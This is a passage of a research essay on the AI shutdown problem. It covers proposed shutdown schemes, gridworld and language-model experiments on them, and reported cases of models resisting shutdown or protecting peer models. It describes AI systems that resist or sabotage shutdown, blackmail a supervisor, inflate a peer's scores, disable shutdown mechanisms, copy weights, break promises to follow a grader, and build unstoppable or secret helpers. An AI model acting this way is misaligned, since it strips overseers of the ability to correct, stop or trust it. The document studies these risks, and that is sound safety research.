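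Goldstein and Robinson reply that successful manipulation only leads to a shutdown, after which people can start again with another agent. That seems right for a robot that talks its operators into pressing the button, but it doesn't cover a robot that gets them to press it by hurting someone. Commenters on the draft raise this problem and add that the agent might do the harm instead of just threatening it. People can usually respond to a blackmailing AI by switching it off, but doing so here would give the agent what it demands. One commenter suggests giving in to every plausible threat immediately. This would limit the damage, but the robot could then get itself shut down by making a threat in the first minute of the day, so it would make few parts.

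Goldstein and Robinson treat such losses as a "safety tax", meaning usefulness given up for safety. They suggest accepting it only during development. Developers would test their methods on agents that want to be shut down, then build agents with ordinary goals for real work. This avoids the manipulation of customers, but the agents they use no longer have a tripwire.

They also suggest two kinds of shutdown, a "happy" one for good work and a "sad" one for misconduct. If the sad one scores −50, breaking the gripper gives −52, so the robot works its two shifts.

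But the sad button brings back the off-switch problem. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the operators will find a genuine fault after the first shift. If they respond with the sad button, the robot ends with −58 instead of −16, so it would run for up to 0.4 × 42 = 16.8 extra hours to keep them from finding the fault. If they respond with the happy button, it ends with −8 instead of −16, so it has a reason to create faults.

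### Helpers that don't want to be off

Suppose the robot can build a helper and finish the job in eight hours, or in nine if it gives the helper a stop mechanism. It gains at least seven units by building the helper, and one more by leaving the mechanism out. This is the weak form of the sub-agent objection, because the robot saves an hour by omitting the mechanism but gains nothing from what the helper does afterwards.

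Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an agent might build specialised helpers that don't seek shutdown. They don't think this is a serious problem, because the agent, like people who build agents, runs the risk that its helper might learn the wrong goal, and wanting to be shut down is a safe goal for almost any job.

But the robot needs the helper to behave only until the robot is off. One commenter describes an agent that builds a research assistant and controls it by force. After people check the assistant's work and switch off the agent, the assistant starts trying to escape. A robot in a hurry also has a reason not to give its helper the shutdown goal, since a helper that wanted to be off might break its own gripper. Another commenter argues that if agents that want to be off sometimes build agents that don't, the second kind will be the ones still running.

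The operators have some influence here, because the robot still wants them to switch it off when the job is done. If they refuse to do so until its helpers are off too, and an unstoppable helper delays this by five hours, the robot ends with −13 without the mechanism and −9 with it, so it fits the mechanism. The refusal doesn't work for helpers the operators don't know about, or for an agent that can reach the button by itself.

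Conitzer lists launching other AIs among the things an agent might do before it shuts down, for instance to make sure the shutdown succeeds. Under the theorem, this is a dangerous ability, so using it requires leaving the inner sandbox. But a helper can be quite simple, like the control software for a second machine. If the ability to write a program and leave it running were enough to open the sandbox, the valve would switch off most agents that are useful for programming.

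### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, aims for an agent that neither seeks shutdown nor avoids it. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. The agent should have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. It has a preference between many pairs of trajectories with the same length.
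2. It has no preference between any two trajectories with different lengths.

"Preference" here describes only what the agent does. The agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

A factory robot with these preferences would rather make 100 parts in two shifts than 90 parts in two shifts. But it chooses at random between making 50 parts in one shift and 100 in two, and would still do so if it could make 1,000 in two. No single utility score can describe this robot, because the one-shift run would have to score the same as every two-shift run, and the two-shift runs have different scores. POST also needs no compensation, whereas utility indifference works only if the compensation exactly matches the loss.

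This doesn't mean the robot decides at random whether to resist a stop. In the real world it can seldom fix the length of its run, only change the odds of each length. Thornley argues that a competent agent will give every length some probability, whatever it does. A further condition governs choices of this kind. Thornley first called it Timestep Dominance and now uses a similar form called Neutrality.

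One option timestep-dominates another if its expected reward, given shutdown at a particular time, is at least as high for every possible shutdown time and higher for at least one. The agent never chooses a timestep-dominated option.

In the two-shift factory, suppose that disabling the button still leaves a 1 per cent chance of a stop after the first shift.

| | Leave the button | Disable it |
| --- | --- | --- |
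| Chance of a stop after one shift | 40% | 1% |
| Reward if stopped after one shift | 50 | 45 |
| Reward if it works both shifts | 100 | 95 |
| Expected reward | 80 | 94.5 |

An ordinary maximiser uses the last row and disables the button. An agent that follows Timestep Dominance compares 50 with 45 and 100 with 95, so it leaves the button alone. The much higher chance of a second shift does not affect its choice.

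Thornley derives this behaviour from POST and the assumption that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. For example, if you don't mind which ice cream you get from a spinning wheel, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

### Planning without caring about the odds

Timestep Dominance doesn't rank two options when one is better for short runs and the other is better for long ones. With some further assumptions, Thornley proves a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Under this condition, the agent judges an option by a weighted sum of its expected utility in short runs and in long runs. Designers can set the weights during training, and the agent's actions can't change them.

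This makes it more sensible than the compensated robot, which chose one large batch worth 102 over two small ones worth 50 each, even though a stop halfway through would spoil the large batch. If designers give one-shift runs a weight of 0.4 and two-shift runs 0.6, the small batches score 80 and the large one 61.2. The neutral robot therefore makes the small batches, and it still doesn't try to influence the stop.

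An agent that ignores how its actions affect the chance of an early shutdown can also be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn a user $1 honestly or $2 by theft, and another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Theft raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent. The agent steals anyway, because $2 is better than $1 if it is shut down early, and $102 is better than $101 if it is not. Thornley replies that people can shut it down and retrain it to count theft as a loss. This is a good answer if they can repair the damage.

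The argument also requires that resisting shutdown have some downside for the agent. If the robot can use the button's wiring to speed up the line slightly, disabling the button is better for both lengths, and the robot does it. Thornley's example is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its off button because the site is convenient. The suggested remedy is several ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

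### A successor built in secret

POST concerns the agent's own shutdown. If the factory robot earns reward only while it runs, it gains 1 unit for either length of run by leaving out its helper's stop mechanism, so it does. If it cares about total output, an unstoppable helper gives 100 for either length, compared with 49 and 99 for a stoppable one, so Timestep Dominance requires the robot to build the unstoppable helper. Changing from a world-state objective to a reward objective matters as much here as under the other schemes.

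Thornley answers that the easiest way for an AI to build another is to copy itself, and a copy would have the same neutral preferences. To produce a capable agent without those preferences, the AI would have to train one, and it would face the same difficulties people face in getting an agent to do what they want. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible kind of resistance. This is a good reply about copies, but the factory helper's control software is neither a copy nor especially hard to write.

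A harder case is an agent that cares about the long-run number of paperclips and builds a successor in secret. Secrecy uses up resources, makes an early shutdown less likely, and keeps people from fighting the successor, since they don't know about it. By themselves, the first two effects look like the kind of trade-off that Timestep Dominance rules out. The table shows how many paperclips the agent expects.

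| | Builds openly | Builds in secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped before the successor is ready | 10 | 5 |
| Still running, and people would fight the successor | 50 | 95 |
| Still running, and people would tolerate it | 100 | 95 |

If people would fight the successor, neither option dominates, so the condition doesn't rule out secrecy. Thornley's answer to a related problem also applies here. If an agent does something openly and people leave it running, that suggests they are willing to let it continue. If they are, the third row applies, and building openly is better for both lengths.

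On these numbers, the agent must be more than 90 per cent sure that people who leave it running will also tolerate its successor. They might instead not have noticed, or have tried to stop the agent and failed. If open misconduct nearly always leads to a shutdown, the agent's choice depends on its guess about a situation that hardly ever happens in training. Even if Thornley is right, the agent still builds a successor with no stop mechanism, though people have a better chance of seeing it.

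In the related problem, an agent treats surviving a struggle as evidence of its own power, and so expects to achieve more afterwards. Thornley replies that surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting shutdown, which in the example raises its chance of continuing to run from 10 to only 10.01 per cent.

### A helper that resists shutdown

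In another of Thornley's examples, neutrality gives the agent a positive reason to build a helper that resists shutdown. The agent has 2 units and is waiting for a coin toss. After a bad toss, it runs for a long time but earns nothing more. After a good toss, it could earn 3 more units, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist the shutdown if the toss is good.

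| | No helper | Helper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad toss, long run, total of 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Good toss, short run, total of 2 | 40% | 10% |
| Good toss, long run, total of 5 | 10% | 40% |
| Average over short runs | 2 | 2 |
| Average over long runs | 2.5 | 3.33 |

The agent doesn't care how many of its runs are long, but the helper raises the average of the long runs by filling them with good tosses. The agent therefore builds the helper if it uses up no resources. Soares and colleagues called this trick "managing the news", and it produces the strong form of the sub-agent objection.

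Thornley replies that the agent must commit itself before the toss, since afterwards resisting would no longer be worthwhile. Building the helper also takes resources, and people can make it take more. If short and long runs count equally, the helper is worth a total of 0.83 units across the two, so the agent won't build it if that means giving up more than about 0.42 units in each kind of run. But the threshold grows with the prize, so if a good toss brought 300 units instead of 3, the agent would give up almost 42 units in each kind of run to build it.

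### A reward that shrinks with repetition

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents to satisfy POST with Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same environment many times in a series and can't remember its earlier runs. In run number i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

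Here a is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, makes short and long runs comparable.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first four runs were all long. The multiplier for the fifth run is 0.9² = 0.81 if it is long and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 if it is short. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember what it did last time, so it has to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as that length allows.

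An agent that follows this policy might still resist being stopped. It could choose a run length at random when it starts, plan for that length, and then protect its plans. A factory robot that had settled on two shifts and started the large batch would have a reason to keep people away from the button, because a stop after one shift would leave it with nothing. The training environments don't test for this, since only the agent's choices determine how long a run lasts.

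### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST in gridworlds, small mazes of squares with coins to collect. In the main gridworld, a run lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten simple agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for collecting coins.

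Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. An 11 to 89 per cent split gives 0.5.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the test to neural networks and to unseen gridworlds. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the task with five possible answers, and tested it on 1,000 more with larger coin values.

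| Agents | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple agents, one gridworld | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new prompts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

In gridworlds they had not trained on, the neural-network agents were more useful with DReST than without it. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds. Among the agents trained with PPO, those without DReST had scored higher on the training gridworlds (0.947 versus 0.886).

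DReST also doesn't need an exact value for m, which designers of a real agent might not know. Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 times the other's. Neutrality was above 0.5 for every value they tried between 0.1 and 10 times the other's value.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high safety tax, meaning that they greatly reduce performance. The usefulness score can't show whether this is true, because it compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the run length the agent chose. In the main gridworld, an agent that always takes the long run collects 3 in coins and a perfectly neutral one averages 2.5, but both can score 1 for usefulness. Both papers deliberately define usefulness this way, because rewarding the agent for total coins would teach it to prefer long runs.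 Thornley expects Neutrality+ to make more advanced agents useful in the ordinary sense, but the experiments don't test that.

The closest thing to a test of resistance is a set of 100 prompts in which the language model could influence a human overseer. In one example, the overseer will probably stop the model early. The model gets 21 coins if stopped early and 46 if stopped late. Influencing the overseer makes a late stop much more likely but reduces these amounts to 8 and 30. The expected total rises slightly, from 23.5 to 24.5. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model 47 per cent.

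That is a large drop, but an agent that followed Timestep Dominance would never influence the overseer here, because 21 is more than 8 and 46 is more than 30. A model that picked between the two answers at random would influence the overseer about half the time. The result therefore seems to show that the model learned to choose at random, but not yet that it refuses to make sacrifices for a later shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents' behaviour under uncertainty more fully.

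Neither paper tested sub-agents. The gridworld agents could only move up, down, left or right, and none of the answers available to the language model involved building or starting another agent.

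## Whether trained AI systems behave as the argument assumes

The reward schemes and the sub-agent objection both assume an agent that works out which action brings the most reward and then takes it. Designers of current AI systems don't build such an agent directly. They train a neural network by using reward to adjust its weights, the very large set of numbers on which its behaviour depends. Training a system this way doesn't by itself show that the finished system will choose actions to get reward.

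### Reward as a training signal

Turner, who developed the attainable-utility penalty, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained system need not seek reward. In each training round, the system acts, a grader scores the result, and an algorithm changes the weights so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. The system may never receive the score as an input. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner for the point that a model can reliably take highly rewarded actions without reasoning about reward or having any concept of it.

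Training can therefore produce quite different systems that earn the same score. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run to the right, not to look for the coin. The two-shift factory robot could likewise learn a habit of running the line, a goal of high factory output, or a goal of high reward, and any of these would make it work both shifts.

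### What each outcome means for the schemes

Suppose the robot has learned only habits. Many training algorithms adjust an action's probability according to how much more or less reward follows it than usual. Under reward removal, zero reward follows every action after a stop request, so training neither strengthens nor weakens anything the robot does then. It may keep the line moving, as it learned to do in the rest of its training. An ideal maximiser needs the bonus for shutting down only to break a tie, but this robot would not learn to stop without it. Whenever the robot happens to shut down after a request, it gets 10 units instead of nothing, which makes shutting down more likely next time. The DReST experiments relied on this kind of learning.

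Whether a robot interferes with its shutdown button before anyone asks it to shut down also depends on practice. It can pick up the habit of disabling the button only if it can reach the button during training. A robot that wants reward, however, might disable the button the first time it can, even without that practice.

A robot that has learned to value factory output is more troublesome. Its designers may have ended its reward at the stop request during training, but that rule isn't part of its goal. It still gains 21 units by leaving out its helper's stop mechanism, whereas a robot that wants reward gains 1. So designers can write a reward objective and get a system with a world-state objective.

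The same can happen with a time limit. Every training run of the laundry robot ends at second 600, so a robot that wants an empty laundry basket earns as much reward as one that wants reward before the deadline. If somebody leaves the robot that wants an empty basket running past then, it keeps folding. The shutdown timer's penalty would teach it to be off at second 600, but it could learn this as an exception to a goal that has no time limit. If it had no way of building a helper during training, it never lost reward for leaving one behind. A robot that always switches itself off on time could therefore still have a strong reason to build an unstoppable helper.

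This problem seems to affect safe interruptibility less, because Orseau and Armstrong's result is about what an agent learns under a given learning rule and doesn't require the agent to want reward.

The schemes are better suited to a system that does want reward, but they then depend on what it believes. It has to believe that nothing it does after a stop request will earn reward, and its beliefs about reward could be wrong. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise that it is in a safety test and still conclude, incorrectly, that the grader rewards following every instruction. After training, there may also be no grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model then has nothing to tie its behaviour to what its developers intended.

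How far ahead such a model looks matters too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as one that tries to get high reward on the current episode, which is a single run of a task. It would have something close to time-bounded reward without anyone designing it that way, and it would lose nothing if people stopped it between episodes. But the paper argues that similar motivations are about as plausible and carry different risks.

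If a model's unintended wishes are that easy to satisfy, developers could satisfy them in return for safe behavior. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that the model would then have less to gain from disempowering its developers, and that they would stop satisfying its wishes if they noticed it acting dangerously. The threat of stopping has the same weakness as a penalty for touching the button, because the model could also avoid it by hiding what it does.

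### Testing whether models seek reward

It is hard to tell a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers want, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
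2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare how often each does what the grader supposedly rewards.

The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models respond, so that the copies can't just imitate an example. Training on documents also avoids stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which might let a capable model recognise that it is being tested.

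The team applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
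| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The late checkpoint therefore mostly followed the grader's preference over that of its own developers. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, produced a similar pattern.

The team also used trivial coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the effect of the grader's preference grew during training. The effect changed comparatively little when the documents instead contrasted the preferences of two other parties, such as users and leadership. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter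 account, gives an example in which a late checkpoint answers 4 when a user asks for a random odd number and the prompt also contains stray data about a grader that rewards even numbers.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

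This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's view, on which trained systems never pursue reward. But it comes from one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and checkpoints without the safety training a released model would have. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The models may really differ, or vigji's documents may be at fault, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs extensively and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

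The experiments also test only whether a model does what it thinks the grader wants on the current task. Such a model may not care about reward on later tasks, but the off-switch argument assumes that it does and would resist shutdown to get that reward.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Theoretical work offers one reason why only some training runs might produce reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, models mathematically what makes a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, with the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very unlikely at the start of training, enough variety can make it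 dominant by the end.

A simplified calculation shows why training on varied tasks can favor a general strategy of working out what the grader wants over habits that each suit one task. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round in which a strategy does well multiplies its odds by 1.01. If every round uses the same task, the general strategy and the habit suited to that task both benefit 1,000 times, so neither gains on the other. If the rounds are divided equally among ten tasks, each habit benefits only 100 times, but the general strategy can still benefit 1,000 times. It would then gain on each habit by a factor of 1.01⁹⁰⁰, or about 7,700.

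This prediction holds only if the general strategy works equally well everywhere, and thinking about the grader may take effort that a habit doesn't. If the prediction is right, though, future systems will resemble the reward-maximiser of the earlier sections more than a robot trained for one job does. Ending the reward would then affect these systems more, but so would the incentives that the schemes leave in place.

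### Do language models resist shutdown?

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety research group, reported the best-known test in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and the models used a command to request each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

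Those models had instructions to finish the problems and none to accept the shutdown. When the user's message also told them to comply with the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if this interfered with the task, and 2 per cent when it was told that compliance took priority over everything else. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* notes that the models Palisade tested resisted more when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt, the general instructions that come before the user's message.

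Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that the models were trying to finish what they took to be their main job. The researchers ran each version of a similar test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted only immediate compliance as success, so a model that paused to save its work failed.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
| --- | --- |
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
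| Told to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The clearer instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, across 500 runs of each. In BlueDot's small replication, o4-mini resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with Google DeepMind's. Seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. Google DeepMind doesn't expect its wording to work in every setting.

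A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objects that clear instructions may outweigh a model's reason to resist shutdown without removing it. The model could have reasoned, as Bostrom and others predicted, that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, but cared more about obeying. One of the investigators answers that protecting the present task differs from having a general tendency, learned in training, to stay on. The first is enough to explain the results.

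Both can be right, since they disagree mainly about how worrying the narrower kind of reasoning is. The test with the shutdown at the end is the most informative here. If a model had other purposes that required it to stay on, it would have some reason to resist after finishing its maths problems, and none of the three models did. In a third of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro had no instruction to comply and didn't do so at once, it raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real challenge.

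These models received no reward during the test, so cutting off reward at the shutdown message would have had no direct effect. The experimenters changed the behaviour by stating which instruction took priority, much as Benavoli and colleagues rank the stop instruction above the task. This works only if training has already disposed the model to follow instructions. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single low-stakes task, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from Grok 4.

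Emphasis on the task may also explain the result of an experiment Thorstad recounts, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 found fictional emails about its planned shutdown and blackmailed the supervisor responsible. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind traced much of this kind of behaviour to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. The risk of sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing without such language, which companies hardly ever use.

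A 2026 benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues tests for a less overt form of resistance. As *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes it, a model judges whether to replace one piece of software with another, sometimes in the role of the existing system and sometimes as its replacement. The benchmark counts the model as biased towards its own survival if it invents switching costs in the first role and dismisses the same costs in the second. Because the same model judges the upgrade in both roles, unclear priorities are less of a problem than in the shutdown tests.

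### Agents that run other agents

The argument assumes that an agent can set other agents to work. This was speculative when Omohundro and Tyler wrote about it but is now ordinary practice. Kahn reports that many companies are starting to use several agents together, sometimes with one managing or assessing another. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, published in September 2026, used about 10,000 agents.

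Whether stopping the first agent stops the rest depends on how people run them. If a single program runs an agent and its helpers, closing that program ends them all, regardless of the agent's goals. A helper that runs as a separate job on another machine carries on unless something cancels it. The platform can cancel the helper if it records which agent started which job, so the agent doesn't need a motive to build a stop mechanism. But if the platform relies on the agent to stop its helpers, whether they stop depends on the agent passing the message on.

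A platform's records also cover only the helpers that agents start through it. *Peer preservation in LLMs* mentions a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had built a message board, formed an unauthorised group, and taken unauthorised actions to help one another. Cancelling every job one agent had started wouldn't necessarily stop agents it had recruited over a message board.

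### Do models protect other models?

If an agent has to pass on a stop request, it matters whether it is willing to have another AI shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight leading models on this. In a fictional company, the model had to assess another AI, its "peer", or manage the files containing the peer's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut down or delete the peer. Nobody asked the model to prevent that, and it learned about the peer only from a record of their past work together.

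All eight models sometimes protected the peer by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Some behaved better when they thought people were watching. Kahn reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had worked well with the peer. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly and argued that the shutdown was unethical. Models also treated their own shutdown differently when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials on average with a peer, and in 1 per cent without one.

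These results are harder to attribute to an emphasis on the task, because the prompts contained no such language and protecting the peer meant doing the task badly. The exact rates are less certain. *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the tests on five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, with more protection for peers that had cooperated. But its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model.

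The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the AI peer was not protected significantly more than the employee. Loyalty among AIs is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a general reluctance to harm a colleague fits better. One of the possible causes Potter and colleagues list is that safety training has made the models' idea of harm too broad.

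The peers in these tests already existed, so the tests don't show whether an agent building a helper would leave out a stop mechanism to save effort, as the sub-agent objection claims. They do suggest a different route to the same result, in which an agent builds a helper that can be stopped, works with it for a while and then won't stop it.

Ending the reward at a stop request might not stop a model from protecting its peers. The replication followed Olmo 3's smallest version through three stages of training. After the first stage, in which models learn by imitating examples, the model protected peers at about the same overall rate as at the end, although it copied weights less often and behaved differently under observation more often. In that model, at least, the behaviour was there before any training on reward.
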